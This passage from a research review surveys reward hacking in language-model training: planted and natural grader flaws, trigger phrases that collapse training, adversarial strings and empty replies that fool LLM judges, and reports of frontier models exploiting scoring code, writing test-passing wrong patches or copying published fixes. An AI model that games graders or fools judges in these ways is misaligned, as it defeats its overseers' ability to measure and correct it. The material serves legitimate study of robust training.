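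However, it matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a thousand actions lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that picks among actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that picks between the two states ends up there half the time.

The guarantee also requires good options to outnumber overrated ones among those that score highly. On a hard task, correct outputs may be rarer than false positives, in which case a random choice among the high scorers is usually wrong. A system that can add the same exploit to any program also multiplies the number of overrated options.

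### Planning for the worst compatible reward

Instead of weakening the search, designers can change what it optimizes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a reference policy, meaning an existing way of behaving that the designers trust to some extent. They assume that U and V have a correlation of r over the situations that this policy encounters, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst V that fits this assumption. The adversary is part of the calculation, and it has a formula. With U and V scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in V is at least

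r × E[U] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[U]²).

Here E[U] is the agent's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy. Any behaviour with an average proxy reward of E[U] needs a χ² of at least E[U]², so the penalty for a worst-case V applies only to movement beyond this minimum. Suppose r = 0.4 and the agent raises U by one standard deviation. With the minimum χ² of 1, V improves by at least 0.4. With a χ² of 1.1 the guaranteed improvement is 0.11, and with a χ² of 2 the worst case is a loss of 0.52. In states that the reference policy never visits, the correlation doesn't constrain V and the worst case has no limit, so the agent has to avoid them.

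Liu and colleagues trained agents in five simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, tomato watering, and a language model trained on a reward model. They compared their method with an earlier one that optimizes a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the actual V. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because it measures worst-case returns with the same kind of adversary they used in training. In a broader test in the traffic and pandemic settings, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels. Their method had higher and less variable average returns over a wide range of those levels.

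The guarantee depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing V. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case return; the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They acknowledge that planning for too broad a set of rewards makes an agent overcautious. One of their variants narrows the set by assuming V is a weighted sum of known features. It does better against adversaries that satisfy this assumption, but loses much of its advantage when V includes a feature the designers left out.

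In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) reduce the drawbacks of caution by applying it to one output at a time. Many training algorithms draw a group of outputs for each prompt and make an output more probable if it scores above the group's average and less probable if it scores below. An error in U does the most harm when it puts an output on the wrong side of the average. For each output, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's final layer that would move the output to the other side of the average. The size of this change is the gap between the output's score and the average, divided by how far the output's internal features are from the group's average features.

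If two outputs both score 0.5 above their group's average, but their features differ from the group's by 1 and 5, the distances are 0.5 and 0.1. When the method allows for a change of 0.1, it multiplies the first output's influence on training by 0.8 and the second's by 0. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, it won more comparisons than the competing methods in most settings, with a larger reward model standing in for V. The method needs only the existing reward model, but it protects only against errors that a small change in the final layer would reverse. If a reward model firmly overrates some feature of an output, such as its format, the distance can be large, and the method barely reduces the error.

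## Controlled experiments: random and systematic errors in training rewards

Theorems on flawed proxies depend on how the proxy's errors relate to V, which nobody knows exactly for a real grader. Experimenters can control this relation by taking a task that a program can check perfectly, such as arithmetic, and corrupting the program's verdicts in a chosen way. The model trains on the corrupted verdicts, which serve as U, while the uncorrupted ones measure V.

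Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each answer 1 or 0. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

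### Random flips

Suppose the grader's errors are random. A correct answer earns an average of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin toss. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO. In the simplest version of their analysis, the fraction w of answers that are wrong changes at the rate

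−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, w falls towards 0, and a smaller J only makes it fall more slowly. If J is 0, w stays where it is on average. If J is negative, w rises towards 1.

When the grader flips every verdict with the same probability f, J is 1 − 2f, so random flips are harmless in principle as long as f is below one half. The same factor appeared in Angluin and Laird's analysis of noisy labels, and the capacity of the binary symmetric channel also reaches zero at one half. However, a receiver who knows that a channel flips 60% of bits can invert them all and do as well as at 40%, whereas a training algorithm uses its rewards as given and learns to give wrong answers.

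To test the analysis, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts. The table gives the share of new problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
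| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change depended on the sign of J, as predicted. The runs don't establish the stronger claim that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as clean training, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. That claim also requires training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back towards the original model. A smaller J moves that point closer to the original model, so random errors lower final accuracy however long training lasts.

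At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues warn that they are especially dangerous. Their formula suggests that this depends on how good the model already is, although it assumes very large groups of answers and the experiment used groups of eight. With 12.8% of answers correct, σ is 0.19 if the grader makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives, so the model should learn more than twice as fast from the first grader. With 87.2% correct, the two values of σ swap and false negatives should do more harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites a conflicting study in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The formula predicts this result for a model that already solves most of the problems, which may explain the conflict.

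### How much noise can a model tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards by question, so that every correct answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. They did not flip single answers because, in their view, that only dilutes the reward and slows training. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped it failed to learn, as expected when J = 0.

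In the 40% run, training rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on two questions in five. The correct rewards on the other three presumably outweighed these because the same habits of reasoning help on many questions, much as repeating a bit makes it possible to correct an error. Lv and colleagues instead suggest that a wrong answer often contains reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept re-examining its work and ran out of space before giving an answer.

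That second experiment weakens the first as evidence of robustness. If rewarding phrases works almost as well as checking answers, MATH-500 scores reveal little about the quality of the grader for this model, whose skills came mostly from earlier training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises the possibility that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related math model, had already seen old benchmark problems. On freshly generated arithmetic, it improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random or incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

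Other models tolerate less noise. Qwen2.5-3B withstood 40% flips but learned more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model's weaker reasoning, which J doesn't measure. Runs with a KL penalty and a fixed training length, which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, lost 0.2 to 30.7 points to random flips. So random noise makes learning impossible at the threshold of one half, but a particular model may fail well below it.

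### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Flipping a verdict with a fixed probability is an odd model of a faulty answer key, because the key for each question is either right or contains a particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang make this criticism in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and they tested keys containing mistakes the model tends to make.

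The effect on J depends on the mistake in the answer key. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and makes other mistakes the rest of the time. If the key contains the common mistake, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. If the key contains a mistake the model never makes, the checker rejects every answer, so J is 0.

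An earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its "wrong" keys at random and found that eight were correct, for instance because a problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

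The model earned 149% more reward during training from the wrong keys than from the right ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes, so a developer watching only the reward would have preferred the worse run. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 at 100%. With 50% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects for random noise and was given the true noise rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data.

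These errors fall where the model is weak, as an adversary's would, but they do only moderate damage, probably because the wrong answer to one question seldom fits the next, so the model can't learn one trick that earns rewards on every question. Answer keys made of random integers between 1 and 1,000 did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, perhaps because the model could match them only by guessing.

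Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

### Systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. The experimenters trained two base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader.

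They then corrupted the grader in one way at a time. Some graders made random errors. Others rejected correct answers with a certain feature, such as a common formatting code for displayed formulas. A third group accepted either wrong answers numerically close to the right one or any answer containing a chosen word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
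|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

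Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds: delay, where accuracy lags but eventually comes close to that of clean training; plateau, where accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level; and collapse, where accuracy falls. Random errors mostly caused delay. However, OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points with random false negatives, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether it would have recovered.

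Systematic false negatives also delayed learning without preventing it, even when the grader rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to 0. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then rose for both. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative, and the grader's verdicts are then accurate.

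By contrast, the model learned to trigger false positives. With the grader that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so the rewards gave the model little to learn from. In the channel theorems, there is a fixed limit on the errors an adversary can introduce, but here errors became more frequent because the model chose the outputs.

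The "python" flaw did the most damage. The model wrote a short program in place of the calculation, rather than just adding the word to its usual working, and then invented the program's output, giving −33.054 where the right answer was 79.637. The false positive rate was low when training began, so J was close to 1. J measured before training would have ranked this grader far above the one that rejected English, but this grader led to worse results.

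The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run on a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

"Certainly" is a less harmful trigger than "python" because a model can open with it and still do the sum correctly. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, computed from the true rewards. In the group of four with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer therefore has a conditional advantage of 0.58 in that group, while a trigger that appears only in a wrong answer has −0.58. A positive value means that the behaviour associated with the trigger tends to go with correct answers.

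To test whether this predicts the outcome, they collected 10,240 answers from the untrained model and listed three-word phrases found in 5% to 15% of them. They then did about 60 training runs, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing one of the phrases. Four runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
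| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, however common they were at the start, because they spread along with the correct answers that contained them. Phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse if they were common. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Rare phrases with a negative advantage died out and did no harm.

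Part of Rad and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the starting frequency matters. When several kinds of answer all earn a reward, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at first. A flawed grader gives a wrong answer containing the trigger the same reward as a correct one, so their starting frequencies affect which one GRPO favors. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but training collapsed with the one that was about twice as common and was nearly clean with the other. That comparison rests on one run per phrase.

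An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw that had ruined both base models had no effect on it. A flaw that accepted answers of a certain length was hard to exploit, and most of those runs showed only delay. The harm an error does therefore depends on the model as well as the grader, and an audit of the grader alone can't predict it.

Flaws that trigger only some of the time are much less dangerous. When the grader accepted answers containing "python" 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. The Qwen run began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the results were close to those of clean training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce this temporary collapse. If a bad output earns more than the model's current average but less than the best output, training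 first moves towards the bad output and stalls there, moving away only as the average catches up.

### When fewer errors do more harm

The near-miss grader accepted answers on either side of the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tried graders that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. Each of these makes strictly fewer errors than the two-sided grader on the same answers, but training with either gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided interval systematically pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

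This is a counterexample to the idea that a grader with a lower error rate is safer to train on. It also shows that a developer can make a grader worse by fixing only half of a flaw.

### How often a perfect grader must step in

If a perfect grader is available but expensive, developers could use it for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. Using the perfect grader at one step in ten meant that runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, only slightly more slowly, but using the perfect grader at every second step prevented this.

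In most cases the model still produced the trigger, and the flawed grader's false positive rate still rose to 100%. The model had learned to combine the trigger with correct working. The flawed grader then accepted everything, so the model could learn only from the steps that used the perfect grader. Using a perfect grader for half of all steps is expensive on tasks where developers resort to a flawed one because a perfect one costs too much.

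Moya and colleagues ran a more severe version of this experiment, starting from models already trained on a mixture of outputs. At the start, 30.5% of all answers were correct, and the tests accepted 69.5%. Twenty rounds of GRPO raised acceptance to 99.4% and lowered correctness to 2.2%, with the same changes in all five runs. If the tests accepted every correct answer, J was about 0.44 at the start, and random errors with that J would have led to steady improvement. Because the exploit was already common at the start, the experiment shows how fast training amplifies a known flaw, but not how a model finds one.

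### Curves of true value under growing pressure

These experiments follow an older line of work that measures how V changes as optimization pressure grows. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as V and small ones as U, found that two simple formulas fit their results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, V changes by

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

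where α and β are constants that depend on the method and on the small reward model's size and training data. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If V peaked at 1,000 candidates, wiping out the whole gain would take about 50 billion. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and continued training can cover that distance far more easily.

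Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models gained less from optimization, but V peaked at about the same KL divergence as for smaller models, and the gap between U and V was similar. A KL penalty raised U at a given KL divergence without any measurable gain in V. The errors in these runs arose because a small model learned from a limited number of labels, so they are more natural than a planted flaw about "python", although V itself was artificial.

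*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. A model can therefore overshoot even without an explicit score to exploit. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for V, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

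Aouad and colleagues later found that the height of the peak grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By that rule, the peak rises by only about 40% across that range. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the peak rose with the size of both the model in training and the language model that judged it. The formula fitted to these results has six coefficients for 16 configurations, and the paper does not present it as a universal law.

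Karwowski and colleagues' simulations showed that V doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a grader that adds the same constant to every score. The ranking stays correct, so best-of-n can't lower V on average. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which V may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

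### Limits of planted errors

These experiments need a perfect checker, which restricts them to tasks such as arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs, where developers have the least need for a flawed grader. Developers most need one for tasks such as long reports or open-ended advice, but nobody can compute V for those tasks, and a large reward model used in its place has flaws of its own.

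The experimenters also picked the flaws. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that the model already wrote in at least 5% of its answers, so their runs show only what happens after a model comes across a flaw. Real graders do contain similar flaws. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a checker that accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000, a natural version of the near-miss flaw. Real graders can also have several flaws that interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" flaw with the rejection of English, the combination only delayed the Qwen model, because answering in Chinese kept it from writing "Certainly", but the OLMo model collapsed.

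Nearly all the models were small, and, by Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 of 46 training studies used a Qwen model. A more capable model could change the results in either direction. It would solve more questions honestly, giving correct answers the head start that decided several of these runs. But the small models only amplified behaviour they already produced by chance. A model that could work out how its grader operates might find flaws too rare to hit by chance, and the starting frequencies that predicted the outcome here would then be a poor guide to the risk.

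## Graders in use: what searches and training runs find

Experimenters who plant an error know where it is, but with a real grader they have to find the errors, and the error rate they report depends on how they search.

Xin tested four widely used checkers of mathematics answers without any search. When Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The rejections are false negatives, which a model can learn to avoid. Xin also made answers that were wrong by one. Three checkers rejected them all. The fourth accepted 16%, but not at random. It accepted all of them when the right answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because it tolerates an error of one part in 10,000.

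### Searching a fixed grader

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first reworded, lengthened, shortened and reordered solutions without changing the mathematics. The scores from two such models, each with 7 billion parameters, changed by an average of 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used the reward models' gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. On a smaller reward model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it raised the average for eight solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The search had much less effect on the two larger models, raising scores on new problems from 0.32 to at most 0.39 for one and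 by no more than 0.02 for the other.

Researchers had found the same contrast between random and chosen changes a decade earlier, in image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel almost any picture, although the classifier coped well with random noise. In 2016 Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard used geometry to explain much of the gap. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to an image, the smallest change that switches the label points straight at the boundary. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length pointing that way, so random noise has to be about √d times as large to have the same effect. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

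Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes an image classifier to make a mistake in 1% of cases. The noise has a total length of about 39, but the decision boundary is only 0.23 away, so a chosen change about 170 times smaller than the noise causes the mistake every time. Ford and colleagues concluded in 2019 that we should expect small harmful changes to exist for any classifier that still makes some errors in random noise. The standard defence has been to train on chosen changes, which helps mainly against the kind of change used in training and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

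Some graders fail after very little search. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models acting as judges a question, the correct answer and a reply with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The table shows some of these judges' approval rates for ten such replies across five sets of questions, alongside their accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary replies.

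| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Empty replies approved, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The judges differ by less than seven points in ordinary accuracy, but by a factor of 13 in how often they approve responses with no content. The 72B Qwen judge approves such responses more often than the 7B one, so a larger model is not reliably safer. Majority voting is not reliably safer either. When Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the 7B judge's approval rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and the 72B judge's fell only to 50.9%.

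A systematic search finds more of these replies. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected short strings that a judge's own underlying model rates as likely text, reasoning that a model in training might plausibly write them too. They kept the strings that turned a rejection into an approval. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, and in 22 of the 24 combinations the collected strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. These rates are upper bounds, because the string replaces the whole reply and a question counts if any string in the collection works. The median string fools a judge on 30% of questions. When Li and colleagues instead appended the strings to wrong solutions, two judges built on Llama models approved 58% and 28% of the solutions, and the judges built on Qwen and Gemma models approved at most 23%.

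Language models can search for flaws in code graders. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the reported problem. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In the first version of the study, which Gupta and Joshi quote, the models succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. Rajan then ran every passing patch beside the correct fix. On three of the 14 tasks counted as exploited, the patch was the correct fix, so the rate with repeated attempts fell to 22.4% of 49 tasks.

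Changing the attacker from Claude Sonnet 4 to the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, while keeping the same tests, raised the rate to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The attack succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run. A grader's exploitable error rate therefore depends on the searcher and how much effort it makes.

The 57.8% figure also depends on what the attacker sees and what counts as a wrong patch. Sonnet 5.5 saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and without them it succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. If a patch counts as wrong only when it fails on a case that the issue describes, the 57.8% falls to 21.8%. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

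### Training against a flawed grader

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness of judges when a training run failed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase eventually made up 94% of the model's outputs.

To measure how often collapse happens, Li and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model against a 30-billion-parameter judge ten times on each of two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, with a different random seed each time. Five runs on MATH and three on GSM8K collapsed, which they defined as at least 200 wrong approvals in a run. The model had written nothing in 88% of the wrong approvals. The judge had the same flaw in all 20 runs, but the model didn't settle on it in 12 of them. At these rates, a developer who tried three runs would have a one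 in eight chance of seeing no collapse on MATH and about a one in three chance on GSM8K.

An exploit raises a model's reward only if the judge approves it more often than the model's ordinary answers. If a judge approves an empty reply two times in three, a model that solves 15% of the problems gains by writing nothing, while one that solves 90% loses. This fits Li and colleagues' results with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same judge. The model solved more problems, and its three runs stayed below the threshold, with 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals.

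Tiwari and colleagues also trained models against two of the process reward models they had searched. The table compares the search and training results for five graders. For the three judges, the search column gives the share of MATH questions on which at least one collected string worked.

| Grader | What the search found | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork process reward model, 1.5B | average score raised from 0.24 to 0.95 | reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
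| Qwen process reward model, 7B | almost nothing | reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |
| Qwen3-30B judge | fooled on 100% of questions | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| General-Verifier judge | fooled on 0% of questions | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | fooled on 99% of questions | no collapse |

Two graders that had withstood the search failed completely in training. The Qwen process reward model looks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so adding text to a flawed solution can't hide the flaw. The search had to keep the flawed solution, but the model in training could drop it. Within 100 training steps, it wrote the same opening sentence every time, which contained no mathematics that could be wrong. The other grader, General-Verifier, made up an answer and approved it when a solution broke off before reaching one. The collected strings, all found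 on other models, had not worked on this judge. In a separate check, Li and colleagues fooled it on 32% of MATH questions with text that imitates a prompt template, so it was less robust than the search suggested.

The opposite happened with Omni-Judge. Most of the strings that fool it imitate the formatting codes of a chat system, and the small model never wrote them. The models in all these runs had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were often far too hard for them, so they rarely earned reward honestly. The table is therefore evidence that a search can mislead in both directions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

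In the first test of process reward models, rewording ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, but rewording had a larger effect after a model had trained against the Skywork grader. Training raised the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording its solutions lowered it to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from style. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork model, but the results probably differ because training moved the outputs into a region the ordinary solutions had not reached, where style affected the score.

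### When a model leaves a flaw alone

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), models trained on tests with many real holes never exploited them more than they had at the start. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. A later project added about a hundred more per task, and 15.3% of an untrained model's solutions that pass the original tests fail the extra ones. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with the same tasks, seeds and amount of computing, and judged both on new tasks with the extra tests. Zhang registered the design and success criterion in advance.

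After 400 steps, the group that had trained on the better tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for calling the flaw harmless. The original tests had inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. Zhang's audit confirmed errors in about half of the solutions that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and the others included correct programs that faulty extra tests rejected. Solutions that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded solutions in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Two other model families gave similar results, and the share did not grow when training was twice as long.

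Zhang argues that the training selected mistakes the model already made and taught it no new ones. The wrong outputs that the weak tests accepted already appeared in samples from the untrained models. On the task with the most such outputs, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. When a correct and an incorrect program both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so training favours neither. Every passing program failed the extra tests in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had a passing program.

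An empty reply earns reward on every question, so rewarding it on one makes it more likely on all the others. A program that gets one exercise subtly wrong but passes its three tests earns nothing on the next exercise. The same difference appeared in the controlled experiments between planted trigger words and wrong answer keys, though here nobody designed the flaws. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the study doesn't rule out that a more capable model would find a pattern common to many weak test suites, such as handling only the inputs that tests usually contain.

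Flawed tests can also do harm before reinforcement learning starts, because developers use them to pick examples for a model to imitate. Rajan ran 873 such examples alongside the correct fixes. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the issue described. Most of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, and a language model reviewing them judged 6.9% of all the examples to be wrong fixes. In two other training sets the figures were 5.4% and 2.3%. Nobody had asked for exploits in these examples, so these rates are closer to ordinary error rates than the 57.8% for a determined attacker is.

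### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi try to fit such results together in a survey. They searched three databases for work up to September 2026, checked the references of four central papers, and kept 58 studies that measure, analyse or reduce grader errors in this kind of training. For each study they recorded the grader; the origin, direction and structure of its errors; the training set-up; the effect on training; and any remedy.

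They conclude that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just slow learning, although the model may also finish at a lower level. Errors that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they start out rare. Systematic errors that it can't trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage. This explains why some papers report that an imperfect grader is good enough and others that noisy data is destructive. The first group flipped verdicts at random, while the second used wrong answers of the kind the model itself tends to give.

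The 58 studies cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Nearly all the studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results come from one seed or one pairing of model and judge, so Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, and none trained agents on long tasks.

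The main finding describes these runs well, but to predict the next one, a developer needs to know what that particular model can discover. For example, the survey lists the weak MBPP tests among errors that the model can't exploit, on the evidence that small models did not exploit them. Graders can also get worse as models improve. In one study the survey cites, a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

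### Reward hacking by frontier models

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and 30.4% of runs on another. METR attributed the difference mainly to the model being able to read all of the scoring code on the second set. Similarly, an adversary on a communication channel does more damage when it can see more.

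Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 benchmark in which 13 frontier models used tools to complete tasks graded by scripts. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks based on real software projects, grades an agent's patch with hidden tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the published fix from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access to the source site was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied patches were correct, so the tests graded the code accurately, but the score no longer measured the ability it was meant to measure. In another test, with the network open, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the task's source repository.

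Wrong patches that pass the tests seem to be rarer when nobody asks for them. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker found such patches for 9 of 112 tasks. Of 1,344 passing patches that five leading models submitted in ordinary use, Rajan's review confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a lower bound, because the review counted a patch as wrong only when several checks agreed. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different runs and a different rule, so the true rate remains quite uncertain.

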